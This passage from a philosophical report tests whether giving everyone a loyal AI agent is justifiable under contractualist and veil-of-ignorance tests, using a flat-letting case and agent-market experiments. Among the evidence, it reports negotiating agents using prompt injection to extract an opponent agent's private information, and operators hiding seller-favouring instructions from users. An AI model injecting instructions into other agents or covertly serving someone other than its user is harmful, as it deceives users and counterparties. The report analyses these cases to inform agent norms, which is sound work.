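# Contractualist and Veil-of-Ignorance Tests for a World Where Everyone Has a Loyal AI Agent

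## Loyal AI agents for everyone, and three ways to test the idea

A loyal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person and gives that person's interests priority over other people's. It might haggle over a phone contract, dispute a parking fine or apply for a flat. The person it acts for is its principal, a term from agency law, which governs brokers, lawyers and others who act in someone else's name. Anyone else the agent's conduct affects is a third party. A third party the agent deals with directly, such as the seller in a negotiation, is a counterparty.

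If everyone has a loyal agent, each person gains an advocate but also has to deal with everyone else's. Some people will lose deals, places and arguments they would otherwise have won. Moral and political philosophers have developed several tests of whether such an arrangement can be justified to everyone it affects. T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule. John Rawls asks which rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and David Gauthier asks which rules self-interested people would reach by bargaining. They did not develop these theories with AI agents in mind, so a verdict on loyal agents is an application of their work, not a conclusion they reached.

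Loyalty is an old legal idea. As *Governing AI Agents* (2025) sets out, the common law puts human agents under a fiduciary duty to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job, because agents are in a good position to help themselves instead. AI agents have shown only limited, though growing, signs of self-interest, but they often fail to serve their users and can deceive them. An early paper, *AI loyalty* (2020), considered treating a system that seems to serve its user while working for someone else as a deceptive trade practice. It also raised the question of whether the maker or the user should pay when a loyal system, doing exactly what it should for its user, damages another person's finances, legal position or body.

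### The agents on sale in late 2026

Two large companies now offer the public something close to a personal agent. Meta released Muse in September 2026. According to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026), it books, buys and negotiates for its user and runs on a separate virtual machine for each person, and Meta promises to keep the conversations away from advertising. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent within a month and a half. About a quarter of them use it on any given day, or roughly 2.5 million people in two countries with some 380 million inhabitants. Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Zuckerberg expects Muse to serve billions of people eventually.

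OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, works inside ChatGPT and, depending on which accounts the user connects, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a prompt. OpenAI launched it in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened it on 2 December to those paying $20, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. It reached the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland the same day. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday jobs such as looking for a cheaper internet deal, starting a refund request when a television drops in price (once the user approves), and watching several websites for apartments that fit a budget. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announces a payment tool that lets Dots complete purchases with the user's approval, at first only for the more expensive plan in the United States.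 According to the same announcement, ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Most of them do not have a Dot, but with that many users, OpenAI could quickly bring Dots to a large share of humanity if the price kept falling.

These products are probably not loyal in the full sense. Muse will be free for most people, and Meta plans to earn a fee, which it expects businesses to pay, on the transactions Muse helps bring about. Meta therefore has a reason to want a sale even when the user would be better off not buying. It also plans to sell subscriptions to business owners who want Muse to help their businesses grow, so its agents could end up on both sides of a purchase.

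A user may have no way of noticing that an agent's loyalty is divided. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent whose operator has instructed it to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. The instruction is in standing text that the operator adds before each user's request. The user gets an item within the limits they set and sees nothing wrong.

### The case for agent advocates

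In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make the fullest argument for giving people their own agents. They sort intermediaries along three dimensions. An intermediary may represent one side, as a lawyer does, or go between the sides, as a matchmaker does. It may advance its principal's interests or someone else's. And it may neutrally relay what passes between the parties, or determine what they can do with each other. Kapoor and colleagues classify today's digital platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and largely determine how their users can interact. An online marketplace, for example, decides which sellers a buyer sees, takes a cut, and may block the two from swapping contact details.

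Kapoor and colleagues expect the first successful AI agents to follow that pattern. They call these "platform agents", meaning agents that a platform company controls and designs to serve its own interests. Platform companies already have the users and the data, and they have billions in AI spending to recoup. An agent that reads someone's email and arranges their purchases would also have about as much information about that person as a close friend does, which would make it easier to manipulate them and harder for them to leave.

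Their alternative is the agent advocate, which the user controls and which acts only in the user's interests, with no competing obligation to a platform. It could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could combine several social media feeds into one, move its user easily from one service to another, or detect when a marketplace is steering its customers. Their argument about power matters most for universal provision, because it requires both sides to have an agent. Two people who can deal with each other only through a self-interested go-between are subject to its arbitrary power. Kapoor and colleagues think they would be free of that power if each had a faithful representative.

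They want three policies to bring this about: broad public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and market regulation that stops platforms from shutting out rival agents. They also want credentials that trace an agent's actions to someone accountable for them, and independent clearinghouses that agents' transactions would pass through. A clearinghouse would look for collusion and fraud, stop agents from manipulating one another, and watch for harm to outsiders. Users could also tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents, to dampen an arms race.

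Kapoor and colleagues do consider third parties, but only marginally. They concede that advocates do nothing about the problems that arise when many agents interact, such as collusion and cascading failures, but deny that advocates necessarily make them worse. They conclude that agent advocates, with suitable governance, are a Pareto improvement on the default path, leaving someone better off and nobody worse off. This can't be literally true, because platform companies would lose business, and weakening them is part of the aim. Even if we count only users, the claim compares advocates only with platform agents. An advocate can serve every user better than a platform agent would and still harm strangers more than some third kind of agent would.

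### Who has an advocate now

Any claim that people gain or lose from universal agents needs a baseline to measure against. The natural one is the world before mass-market agents, where advocacy is already very uneven. Lawyers, consultants, brokers and personal assistants work mainly for the wealthy, as Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. Everyone else is left to read contracts themselves, and they usually don't read them. Pattison and colleagues think that agents could give ordinary people much of the help the rich now buy, such as comparing prices, negotiating terms, challenging unfair charges and completing complicated paperwork.

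Software agents exist in this baseline too, but largely on the platforms' terms. Pattison and colleagues, writing about the United States, describe an arms race in which websites block automated visitors, often in secret, and agent developers find ways around the blocks. Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* all restrict automated access in their terms of service. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, the emerging standard would require an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform. Pattison and colleagues would reverse the presumption, so that anyone allowed to use a service could ordinarily send an authenticated agent to use it. A platform could restrict the agent only to prevent concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means that works.

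The baseline therefore contains two inequalities, one between people who can hire help and people who can't, and one between users and platforms. Giving everyone a loyal agent would probably shrink both. Whether it would also create new inequalities depends on how good each person's agent is and on what agents are allowed to do to other people.

### Why an impartial person might want partial agents

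An AI agent that puts one person first can pass an impartial test, because equal concern for everyone does not require everyone to look after everyone. A hospital that cares equally about its patients still assigns each of them a particular doctor, since a doctor who knows the case does better than a whole staff dividing its attention evenly. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, called this assigned responsibility in a 1988 article, where he treated duties to fellow citizens as general duties that the moral community has assigned to particular agents. An AI agent with years of its principal's correspondence is likewise much better placed to know what that person wants than what strangers want. This reasoning supports pressing one person's claims hard only where the others have competent advocates too.

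### Three rules of loyalty

"Everyone has a loyal agent" leaves open how far the agents may go. Three rules give different answers.

1. Unrestricted loyalty: an agent does whatever the law allows to advance its principal's interests.
2. Bounded loyalty: an agent favours its principal within fixed duties to third parties.
3. Impartial agents: an agent gives everyone affected equal weight, and its principal counts as one among them.

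Suppose an agent is selling its principal's old car in a place where the law doesn't require private sellers to volunteer faults. The agent knows that the gearbox slips on cold mornings. Under unrestricted loyalty, it keeps quiet and holds out for the best price it can get. Under bounded loyalty, it must tell the buyer if its duties include disclosing serious defects, but it may stay silent if they only forbid lying. Either way, it can then bargain hard. An impartial agent tells the buyer about the gearbox and gives equal weight to the seller's wish for a high price and the buyer's wish for a low one.

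Bounded loyalty is a family of rules, and much of the argument is about which duties to include. Even under unrestricted loyalty, existing law protects third parties to some degree. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains why this protection is necessary. If the law always favoured principals, they could keep the profitable contracts their agents signed and disown the bad ones, so nobody could rely on an agent's word. The stricter a country's contract and consumer protection law, the smaller the gap between unrestricted and bounded loyalty. The gap remains wide where the law has relied on human agents being slow, expensive or easily embarrassed.

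Existing proposals fall at different points in this range. *AI Agents and the Law* leans towards unrestricted loyalty: in one of its scenarios, a developer who builds its own definition of harmlessness into an agent interferes with the loyalty that agency law expects. The advocates proposed by Kapoor and colleagues act only for their users, but clearinghouses police how they treat each other. This is bounded loyalty, with some of the bounds imposed from outside the agent.

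### The tests

All the tests below are based on what people would agree to, or could not reasonably refuse, but they differ in how they describe those people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* draws the main distinction between contractarian theories such as Gauthier's, in which people seek agreement out of self-interest, and contractualist theories, which start from people's equal moral status. Scanlon and Rawls are both contractualists, but Scanlon's parties know who they are, while Rawls puts his behind a veil of ignorance, which hides from each of them which position in society they will occupy. The economist John Harsanyi proposed his own veil before Rawls did, and he handled the uncertainty differently enough to need a separate row.

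| Test | Who the parties are | What they know | What moves them | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon: reasonable rejection | Everyone the rule affects, each objecting on their own behalf | Their own circumstances | A wish to justify themselves to others | Every alternative faces an objection from someone at least as strong as the strongest objection to this rule |
| Rawls: veil of ignorance | Free and equal citizens choosing the framework of their society | General facts about society, but not their own place in it | Their own interests, whoever they turn out to be | All would choose it; Rawls has them judge by the worst position (maximin) |
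| Harsanyi: equal-chance veil | Anyone choosing as if equally likely to be each person | What each position is like, but not which one will be theirs | Their own expected well-being | It gives the highest average well-being |
| Gauthier: mutual advantage | Self-interested bargainers | Their own position, and what they would have without a deal | Their own gain | Each does better than at the baseline, on terms that all have reason to accept and keep |

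Rawls's test is narrower than the others. It concerns the general framework of a liberal society, while Scanlon's concerns what any person owes to any other. A rule for shopping assistants might look too minor for Rawls's test, but less so once agents handle most people's job applications, tenancies and disputes with officials.

No recent preprint seems to apply any of these tests to a rule that gives everyone a loyal agent, though a philosophy journal or forum may have published something that does. The closest is *Agentic Inequality* (2025), which discusses "universal basic agency". This proposal treats access to AI agents as a primary good in Rawls's sense, an all-purpose means that people need whatever they want from life. Justice therefore entitles every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people can deploy stronger ones. The argument covers who gets an agent but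 doesn't settle how aggressively an agent may pursue its user's interests. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that if agents represent people, an unfair division of resources among agents can become an unfair division among people, although the two need not match, since some agents will act for companies or groups.

Other work uses Scanlon's and Rawls's ideas to explore how AI could help with moral reasoning, whereas this report uses them to reason about AI itself. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) turns Scanlon's test into a procedure for making moral decisions. Under this procedure, an objection is valid only if an individual makes it on their own behalf and it holds for anyone in the same position. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) considers whether language models, which have no class, race or biography of their own, might help people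 approach the impartial viewpoint Rawls described.

### A hundred flats

This simple case can be put to every test. A city has 100 identical new flats to let at the same rent. A thousand households apply, each through its own AI agent, and no household may get more than one flat. The landlord decides which households get the flats. For each agent, its own household is the principal, the landlord is the counterparty, and the other 999 households are third parties. The households differ in need, as a flat would get a few of them out of a shelter and give most a shorter journey to work or a spare room.

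Under unrestricted loyalty, an agent may apply within a second of the listing appearing, hold on to offers elsewhere while its household decides, and search public records for lawful grounds to challenge rival applicants. Under bounded loyalty, it argues its household's case just as energetically but has duties such as making no misleading statements, giving up unwanted offers promptly and leaving rivals' records alone. An impartial agent that learns of a household in greater need tells the landlord, even if its own household loses the flat as a result. In the baseline, there are no AI agents, and the same thousand households fill in the forms themselves, except for a few that can afford to pay someone who knows how landlords choose.

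None of the rules adds a flat, so 100 of the 1,000 households move in under each of them. A household that knew of nothing that set it apart from the others would put its chance of getting a flat at one in ten.

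## Reasonable rejection applied to a rule of loyalty

Whichever rule applies, 900 households miss out, so missing out can't be enough to condemn a rule. A household needs an objection to what this particular rule did to it, and that objection has to hold up when compared with the objections other people would raise to the alternatives. Scanlon built an account of right and wrong on comparisons of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

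### How the test works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Scanlon's formula, which says an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". Hieronymi's *Of Metaethics and Motivation* quotes a version that is easier to apply to a single rule: an act is wrong if and only if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. These people all want to find principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. Someone who rejected every rule that burdened them at all would not have that aim.

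Scanlon asks what people could reject, rather than what they would accept, partly because some people are too self-sacrificing. Jussi Suikkanen explains in an introductory chapter on contractualism that such people might agree to principles that are very bad for them, and it would then seem right to treat them badly.

A principle might allow an agent to hold a spare offer of a flat until the landlord's deadline. To test it, we first imagine the lives people would lead if everyone accepted it, which Scanlon calls standpoints. One standpoint is that of a household with two offers and a fortnight to choose between them, and another is that of a family that spends the same fortnight in a shelter because a flat it could have had is standing empty.

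The family's objection has to rest on what Scanlon calls generic reasons, which anyone in that position would have. Physical harm, poverty and being unable to trust other people all qualify, but a personal dislike of ground-floor flats does not. *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) points out that generic reasons are present in only some of the cases a principle covers, which makes the principle seem too broad. For example, a ban on holding spare offers would apply even in a week when nobody else wanted the flats.

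Objectors must also speak only for themselves. The family can't add its neighbours' disappointments to its own, or complain that the rule makes the world worse in general. In 1998 Scanlon allowed objections to be compared only one against one. *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon 2025) drops that restriction, which will matter when agents number in the millions. But a person's own reasons can go beyond their welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. The victim of the racist principle has an extra objection, because the way the burden was assigned is disrespectful. A household could similarly object if a rival's agent searched the household's old court records, even if the agent found nothing.

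A person can't reasonably reject a principle that burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else more. One alternative to the principle about spare offers is to require agents to release unwanted offers promptly. The household with two offers would then lose some time to think, but that is a much weaker objection than the family's objection to another fortnight in a shelter. The family can therefore reasonably reject the principle.

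Scanlon insists that we count the effects of everyone living by a principle, as well as the effects of each act. One reason is that small burdens add up for the person who bears them. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which each act of pollution costs any one person less than ten cents but many people pollute. Another reason is that sacrifices add up for the people who must make them. A third is that people want to know in advance how others will treat them, which is the most important reason for a rule of loyalty.

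### An argument for taking sides

Scanlon does not discuss AI agents in this work, but it contains the materials for a fairly strong argument that they may be loyal:

1. Everyone has strong reason to want someone reliably on their side when they deal with landlords, employers, sellers and officials.
2. Impartial agents cannot give people that assurance.
3. The burdens that loyal agents put on other people are smaller than the loss of that assurance.
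4. So no one can reasonably reject a rule that lets agents be loyal.

The first premise draws on what Scanlon, following John Stuart Mill, calls security. People want strangers to stay out of their homes, and they also want good reason to expect that strangers will. A tenant facing an eviction hearing has a similar reason to want to know beforehand that the agent preparing their case will press it.

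But the same tenant also wants security against everyone else's agents. Scanlon makes a related point about Parfit's case in which Grey could give White an organ, losing a few years of life while White gains many more. Parfit thinks Scanlon's test would let White demand the organ. Scanlon replies that Parfit considers a single transfer and ignores what living under the rule would be like. If organs always went to whoever would gain most from them, White could keep this one only until someone else would gain more from it. Everyone is a possible donor as well as a possible recipient, so the right to demand an organ is worth less than it seems.

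Unrestricted loyalty loses much of its value in the same way. An agent that misleads the landlord about its household's need is useful while other agents are honest. Once they all do it, the landlord stops believing any of them, and the family in the shelter can't convince the landlord of its real need. Scanlon compares the organ case to Kant's example of someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay, which works only while lenders generally trust promises. When everyone has an advocate, people still have reason to want one, but much less reason to want one that will lie for them.

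Scanlon's treatment of promises supports the second premise. If people could break a promise whenever this would help a third party more than keeping it would help the person they had promised, promises would be meaningless. Scanlon thinks people could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this. An impartial agent's help would be almost as unreliable as such promises, because the agent would work for its principal only until it met somebody with more at stake.

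Impartial agents would offer the family in the shelter a different kind of assurance, because the other 999 would give it as much weight as their own households. The family might well prefer a thousand impartial agents to a single devoted one. The second premise is more convincing for people who have an ordinary claim or have trouble making a good one understood.

A bigger gap in the argument is that it compares loyalty with impartiality and skips bounded loyalty, although the test requires a comparison with every alternative. Under Scanlon's own principle about promises, a promise may not bind someone when breaking it is the only way to help a person in serious need. He doesn't think anyone can say exactly how serious the need must be, because the answer depends partly on how far each exception would weaken people's ability to rely on promises in general. A rule of loyalty could have the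 same structure. An agent that tells the landlord nothing false and releases offers its household doesn't want is still reliably on that household's side.

The third premise is plausible for a haggle over a phone contract, where the other side loses a little money and can walk away. It is false for spare offers, as the fortnight in the shelter shows. The case of the slipping gearbox is harder to judge. The buyer of the car may face a large repair bill, while a seller who has to disclose the fault loses only the extra money the buyer would have paid without knowing about it. That favours disclosure, but less so if buyers know that sellers' agents keep quiet and can get a car inspected cheaply.

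If an agent learns of a household in greater need and doesn't tell the landlord, the needier household seems to have the stronger objection in that one case. A rule of loyalty can still be justified, because the needier household has its own agent to put its case to the landlord, and because people could hardly rely on agents that might argue against them at any moment. This defence would mostly fail if the needier household had no agent, or a bad one.

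The argument therefore supports bounded loyalty over impartial agents, at least where everyone has a competent agent, and gives unrestricted loyalty very little support. The bounds also have to become common practice. If 999 agents hold on to spare offers, a household whose agent quietly releases its own gives something up but hardly helps the family in the shelter. Scanlon thinks that when people need a shared norm and don't have one yet, privately doing the right thing is not enough, and they must make some effort to establish one, for example by announcing that they are willing to follow it. For agents, that duty would fall most naturally on the companies that make them, since one company could commit millions of agents at once.

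### Permission or requirement

Even with its limits added, the argument shows only that agents may be loyal. Showing that they must be would require a reasonable objection to every principle that permits impartial agents. A user who wanted an agent to take their side and unknowingly got an impartial one could reasonably object, but a user who knowingly chose an impartial agent could not. Strangers would mostly gain from that choice.

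An argument of Scanlon's gives a further reason to permit loyal agents rather than require them. Some people, thinking only of themselves, might give up the right to keep their organs in return for a claim on other people's. Others might refuse, and both choices could be reasonable. A principle that imposed either choice on everyone would take away an option that some people had good reason to want, which Scanlon counts against it. Likewise, some people may want an agent that would let a flat go to a family in greater need, and a compulsory rule of loyalty would deny them one.

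Loyalty can become a requirement once someone has promised it. Under Scanlon's principle of fidelity, people must normally do what they have assured someone they will do, if they had good reason to believe that the other person wanted this assurance and might rely on it. They can't complain that this is a burden, because they could have avoided it by giving no assurance. A company therefore has to supply a champion for the user if it advertises its agent as one, but not if it openly sells an impartial agent.

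Permitting agents to be loyal doesn't oblige anyone to provide them for everybody, which would require a principle about giving aid. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, makes it wrong not to prevent something very bad when one could do so with a slight or moderate sacrifice. Losing a home because nobody explained the tribunal's forms may be bad enough, but overpaying for broadband isn't. On this principle, the case for free agents is much stronger for dealing with courts and benefit offices than for shopping.

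### An advocate with no life of its own

Philosophers often defend human partiality by appealing to the partial person's own life. Someone who had to spend all their time and money on strangers would have no room for projects of their own. Scanlon describes a person who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised. Each rescue might be a modest burden, but a duty to keep making them could take over that person's life. Human advocates such as lawyers can make a similar appeal, since they have families, consciences, and limited time.

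As far as anyone knows, an AI agent such as Muse or a Dot has no friendships or free time that duties to strangers could interfere with. We should therefore leave out every reason that concerns the agent's own life and consider only the reasons of the person it serves. If some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, those would count as well.

Third parties can ask for more care from an AI agent than from a human one. Checking a thousand times a day whether a remark might mislead someone, or whether a spare offer was keeping another family waiting, would exhaust a human assistant. For an AI agent, each check takes a little computing time. Anyone who objects to such a duty therefore has to point to a cost to the principal, such as a lost sale or a higher price.

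It may also follow that agents have less licence to favour their principals than the principals would have to favour themselves. A woman looking for a flat doesn't have to find out whether other applicants need it more, partly because if she had to do this for everything she wanted, she would have little time for anything else. That reason doesn't apply to her agent, which could do it while she slept. But she still wants the flat, and she wants to run her life without a stream of messages about people with better claims to what she has. Scanlon would count her wish to be free of such demands as another form of security, which we have to balance against other people's need for help. Strangers' needs count for somewhat more when an AI does the looking, though probably not as much as hers.

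In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and not simply with its user's preferences. They want everyone with a stake in those standards to negotiate them, so loyalty would be part of an assistant's job only as far as people outside the relationship had agreed to it.

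### Applbaum on adversary roles

Lawyers, lobbyists and campaign strategists often give a simpler defence, that their job requires them to take sides. Applbaum (2000) argues in *Ethics for Adversaries* that this is not enough, because institutions and the roles they create ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong.

He imagines two countries. In Badland, people pursue their own advantage by any means they can get away with. Avarice talks Bully into buying a worthless painting, Bully dumps toxic waste near Cutthroat's backyard, and Cutthroat won't repay a loan from Avarice. In neighbouring Roland, people have the same motives, but each appoints a trustee to pursue their interests and serves as trustee for someone else. The trustees sell the same sort of painting, lobby for a law that permits the dumping, and use the courts to get their clients out of debt.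 The harms are the same as in Badland, yet the people of Roland are proud of their virtue because each has faithfully served a client.

Roland is close to a world in which everyone has an agent with unrestricted loyalty. Applbaum asks how a professional can have a duty to do for a client what would be wrong to do for themselves. A promise to the client can't explain this duty, because a promise to wrong someone has no moral force. Renaming the act doesn't help either, because a lie called "zealous advocacy" is still a lie. Another evasion is to blame the role rather than the person who fills it. AI agents make this evasion more tempting, because the user can blame the software and its maker can blame the user.

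Defenders of adversary roles also appeal to the good of the whole system. Their strongest claim is that everyone does better when all act as partisans than when all try to consider everything. A more modest claim is that if some people are partisans, it is best for everyone to be, though it might be better still if nobody were. Much of the appeal of personal agents is of this modest kind. For example, a tenant needs an agent because the landlord has one. This reasoning supports restraining both agents as much as it supports giving the tenant one.

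Applbaum adds that an act may be wrong to do even when it would not be wrong to allow. A legislature might sensibly decide not to police every bluff an agent makes, but it wouldn't follow that a company may build an agent that bluffs.

Applbaum thinks the most promising defence comes from fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share. Philosophers normally use this principle to argue for duties, but Applbaum uses it to argue for a permission. Roughly, if someone willingly profits from a game in which players use hard tactics, it can be fair to use those tactics on them. For example, two people who both choose to bargain through capable agents could hardly complain about each other's tough opening offers. Universal provision helps this defence because nearly everyone would be taking part.

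Many users, however, might have an agent only because every landlord and employer now expects one, and such users are not willing players. A family that keeps losing flats to better agents may not be benefiting either. Applbaum himself concludes that adversary professions typically don't meet the conditions under which the people they harm could reasonably accept the harm. For AI agents, fair play seems to justify little beyond hard bargaining between willing users whose agents are about equally good. It would not justify digging through a rival applicant's past.

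The argument for loyalty from Scanlon's test is consistent with all of this. It rests on people having good reason to want a job that requires loyalty to exist, not on loyalty being acceptable because it is the agent's job. It also has to justify that job to the people affected by the agent's loyalty to someone else.

### Does "reasonable" assume the answer?

A common objection to Scanlon's test is that it is circular. If people may reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, they must already know which acts are wrong, and then they don't need the test. With agents, the worry is that whether people call an objection to hard bargaining reasonable will depend on whether they already think such bargaining is unfair.

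Contractualists reply that "it is wrong" and "it is unfair" are not allowed as grounds for rejecting a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that wrongness is the result we reach after comparing what happens to individuals under different principles, not something that itself happens to an individual. Scanlon adds that "reasonable" need not be a moral word. Just as a reasonable belief is one that a person has sufficient reason to hold, given the evidence, a reasonable rejection is one that a person has sufficient reason to make, given how the principle would affect them and how the alternatives would affect others. He would not let anyone defend keeping an organ by saying that people have a right to their organs, because a right is one of the things his theory is meant to explain. In the same way, a seller has to object to the lower price rather than say that their agent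 is entitled to keep quiet about the gearbox, and the buyer has to object to the repair bill rather than say that the agent cheated.

That deals with the simplest form of the objection, but people still have to judge whether one reason outweighs another, and those judgments may already contain moral views. Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, calls this one of the main problems for his approach and admits that he is still struggling with it. He also thinks that in Parfit's case it seems obvious that Grey may keep the organ but much less obvious how the reasons on each side balance, so it is odd to claim that whether Grey may keep it depends on that balance.

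Reasonable people can also disagree about rules of loyalty, more in some cases than in others. Almost anyone who compares two weeks in a shelter with having a little less time to choose a home will reach the same verdict on whether an agent may hold spare housing offers for its user. But a used-car dealer and a first-time buyer may never agree on what the dealer's agent should disclose about the gearbox, even if both are trying to be reasonable, and the reasonable-rejection test has no further way to settle their disagreement.

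### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

The closest work on AI is *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Geoff Keeling. They criticise two popular answers to the question of what values an AI system should have: that it should do what people intend, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They consider both incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance to a system that works in many settings with several parties. They also think the usual justifications for these answers are of the wrong kind, since they give too little weight to the need to justify AI systems' actions to the people affected. That criticism applies directly to unrestricted loyalty, because an agent could carry out its household's intentions perfectly and still give the other 999 households no reason to accept what it did.

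In place of those answers, Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI systems should follow principles that come out of fair processes. The idea goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), in which Gabriel argued that theorists should look for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to find the true moral principles for AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies this to assistants. It suggests principles that set out how far each party's claims properly extend, and says that these would best come from fair public deliberation. It adds that developers' early choices matter, because developers have to specify some rules or principles to train a model at all.

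Current training methods are far from a fair process. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written list of principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a model's answers are correct or makes those answers politically legitimate.

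A fair process and Scanlon's test can also give different results, because Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, whatever they actually decide. Most of the thousand households are in no great hurry to move, so after a fair and open debate they might vote to let agents hold spare offers until the deadline. The family in the shelter could still reasonably reject that rule.

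## Who bears the burdens of other people's agents

In Scanlon's terms, other people's loyal agents create at least five standpoints, each with its own complaint:

- A counterparty may pay more, receive less or spend longer on a deal than they would have with an unaided person.
- A rival wants the same scarce thing as the agent's principal, and loses it to an agent they never dealt with and could not walk away from.
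- A bystander is neither dealing nor competing with anyone, but still puts up with side effects, such as a website that slows down under agents' traffic.
- Someone with a weaker agent gets worse deals and loses more contests than people with stronger ones.
- Someone with no agent has to face other people's agents alone, and may find that some services no longer deal with people at all.

One person can be in several of these positions at once. A tenant whose cheap agent fails to get them a flat is both a rival and someone with a weaker agent.

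Not all of these complaints count against loyalty itself. We can test each one by asking whether it would still hold if everyone's agent were equally good. A buyer can object to a seller's agent lying about a gearbox, however good the buyer's own agent is. But if the buyer objects only that the seller's agent bargained better, equally good agents would resolve the complaint.

### An office market with two grades of agent

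The best evidence on how much worse off a weaker agent leaves its user comes from *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a week-long market in December 2025 for 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend and instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

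Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a fifty-fifty chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Until they had filled in a survey, the participants didn't know that the models differed or which version would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

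In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost a buyer or seller roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, against $18.63 when both sides had Opus. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, so the sales from Opus to Haiku probably also involved somewhat more expensive goods.

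The people who lost out mostly didn't notice. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's results, a split that could easily be chance. They still have a complaint, because they would have reason to object if they knew. A disadvantage nobody can see is also a problem for a rule that is supposed to be public.

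We shouldn't rely too heavily on the exact figures, because the stakes were small and the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents. Anthropic also didn't try to make the market adversarial, and a colleague's agent is probably less aggressive than a debt collector's would be. Anthropic warns that its estimates of the price effects may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

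### Tough agents and good agents

Some participants wanted a friendly agent because they would be trading with coworkers, while one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. In this market, an agent's aggressiveness posed little risk to the other side, and less than its ability did.

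A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), points to the same conclusion. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books after a five-minute chat about what each person liked to read. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that an agent's negotiating results depended more on its model than on its instructions.

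Agents instructed to be tough and unsparing still did slightly better, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026). Some more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. That helped the other participants, but a user who had expected their agent to put them first would have grounds to object. The same report, which draws on the *Financial Times*, says Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers look after a client while keeping the outcome fair to the other side.

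Toughness can also backfire. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Walsh reports for the MIT Sloan School of Management that warm agents consistently did better. Aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to reach no deal. So an agent that serves only its principal often has good reason to be pleasant to the counterparty.

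A loyal agent does not always have reason to be honest. Prompt injection, in which one agent slips instructions into a message hoping the other agent will obey them, could be highly effective in the same competition. In one negotiation, an agent used it to try to get private information out of its opponent. Giving everyone equally good agents would not solve the problem, because the agents could do this to each other. Where the law does not forbid prompt injection, the counterparty has a complaint against unrestricted loyalty itself. Bounded loyalty can answer that complaint with a duty not to tamper with other people's agents.

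### The price of a weaker agent in larger deals

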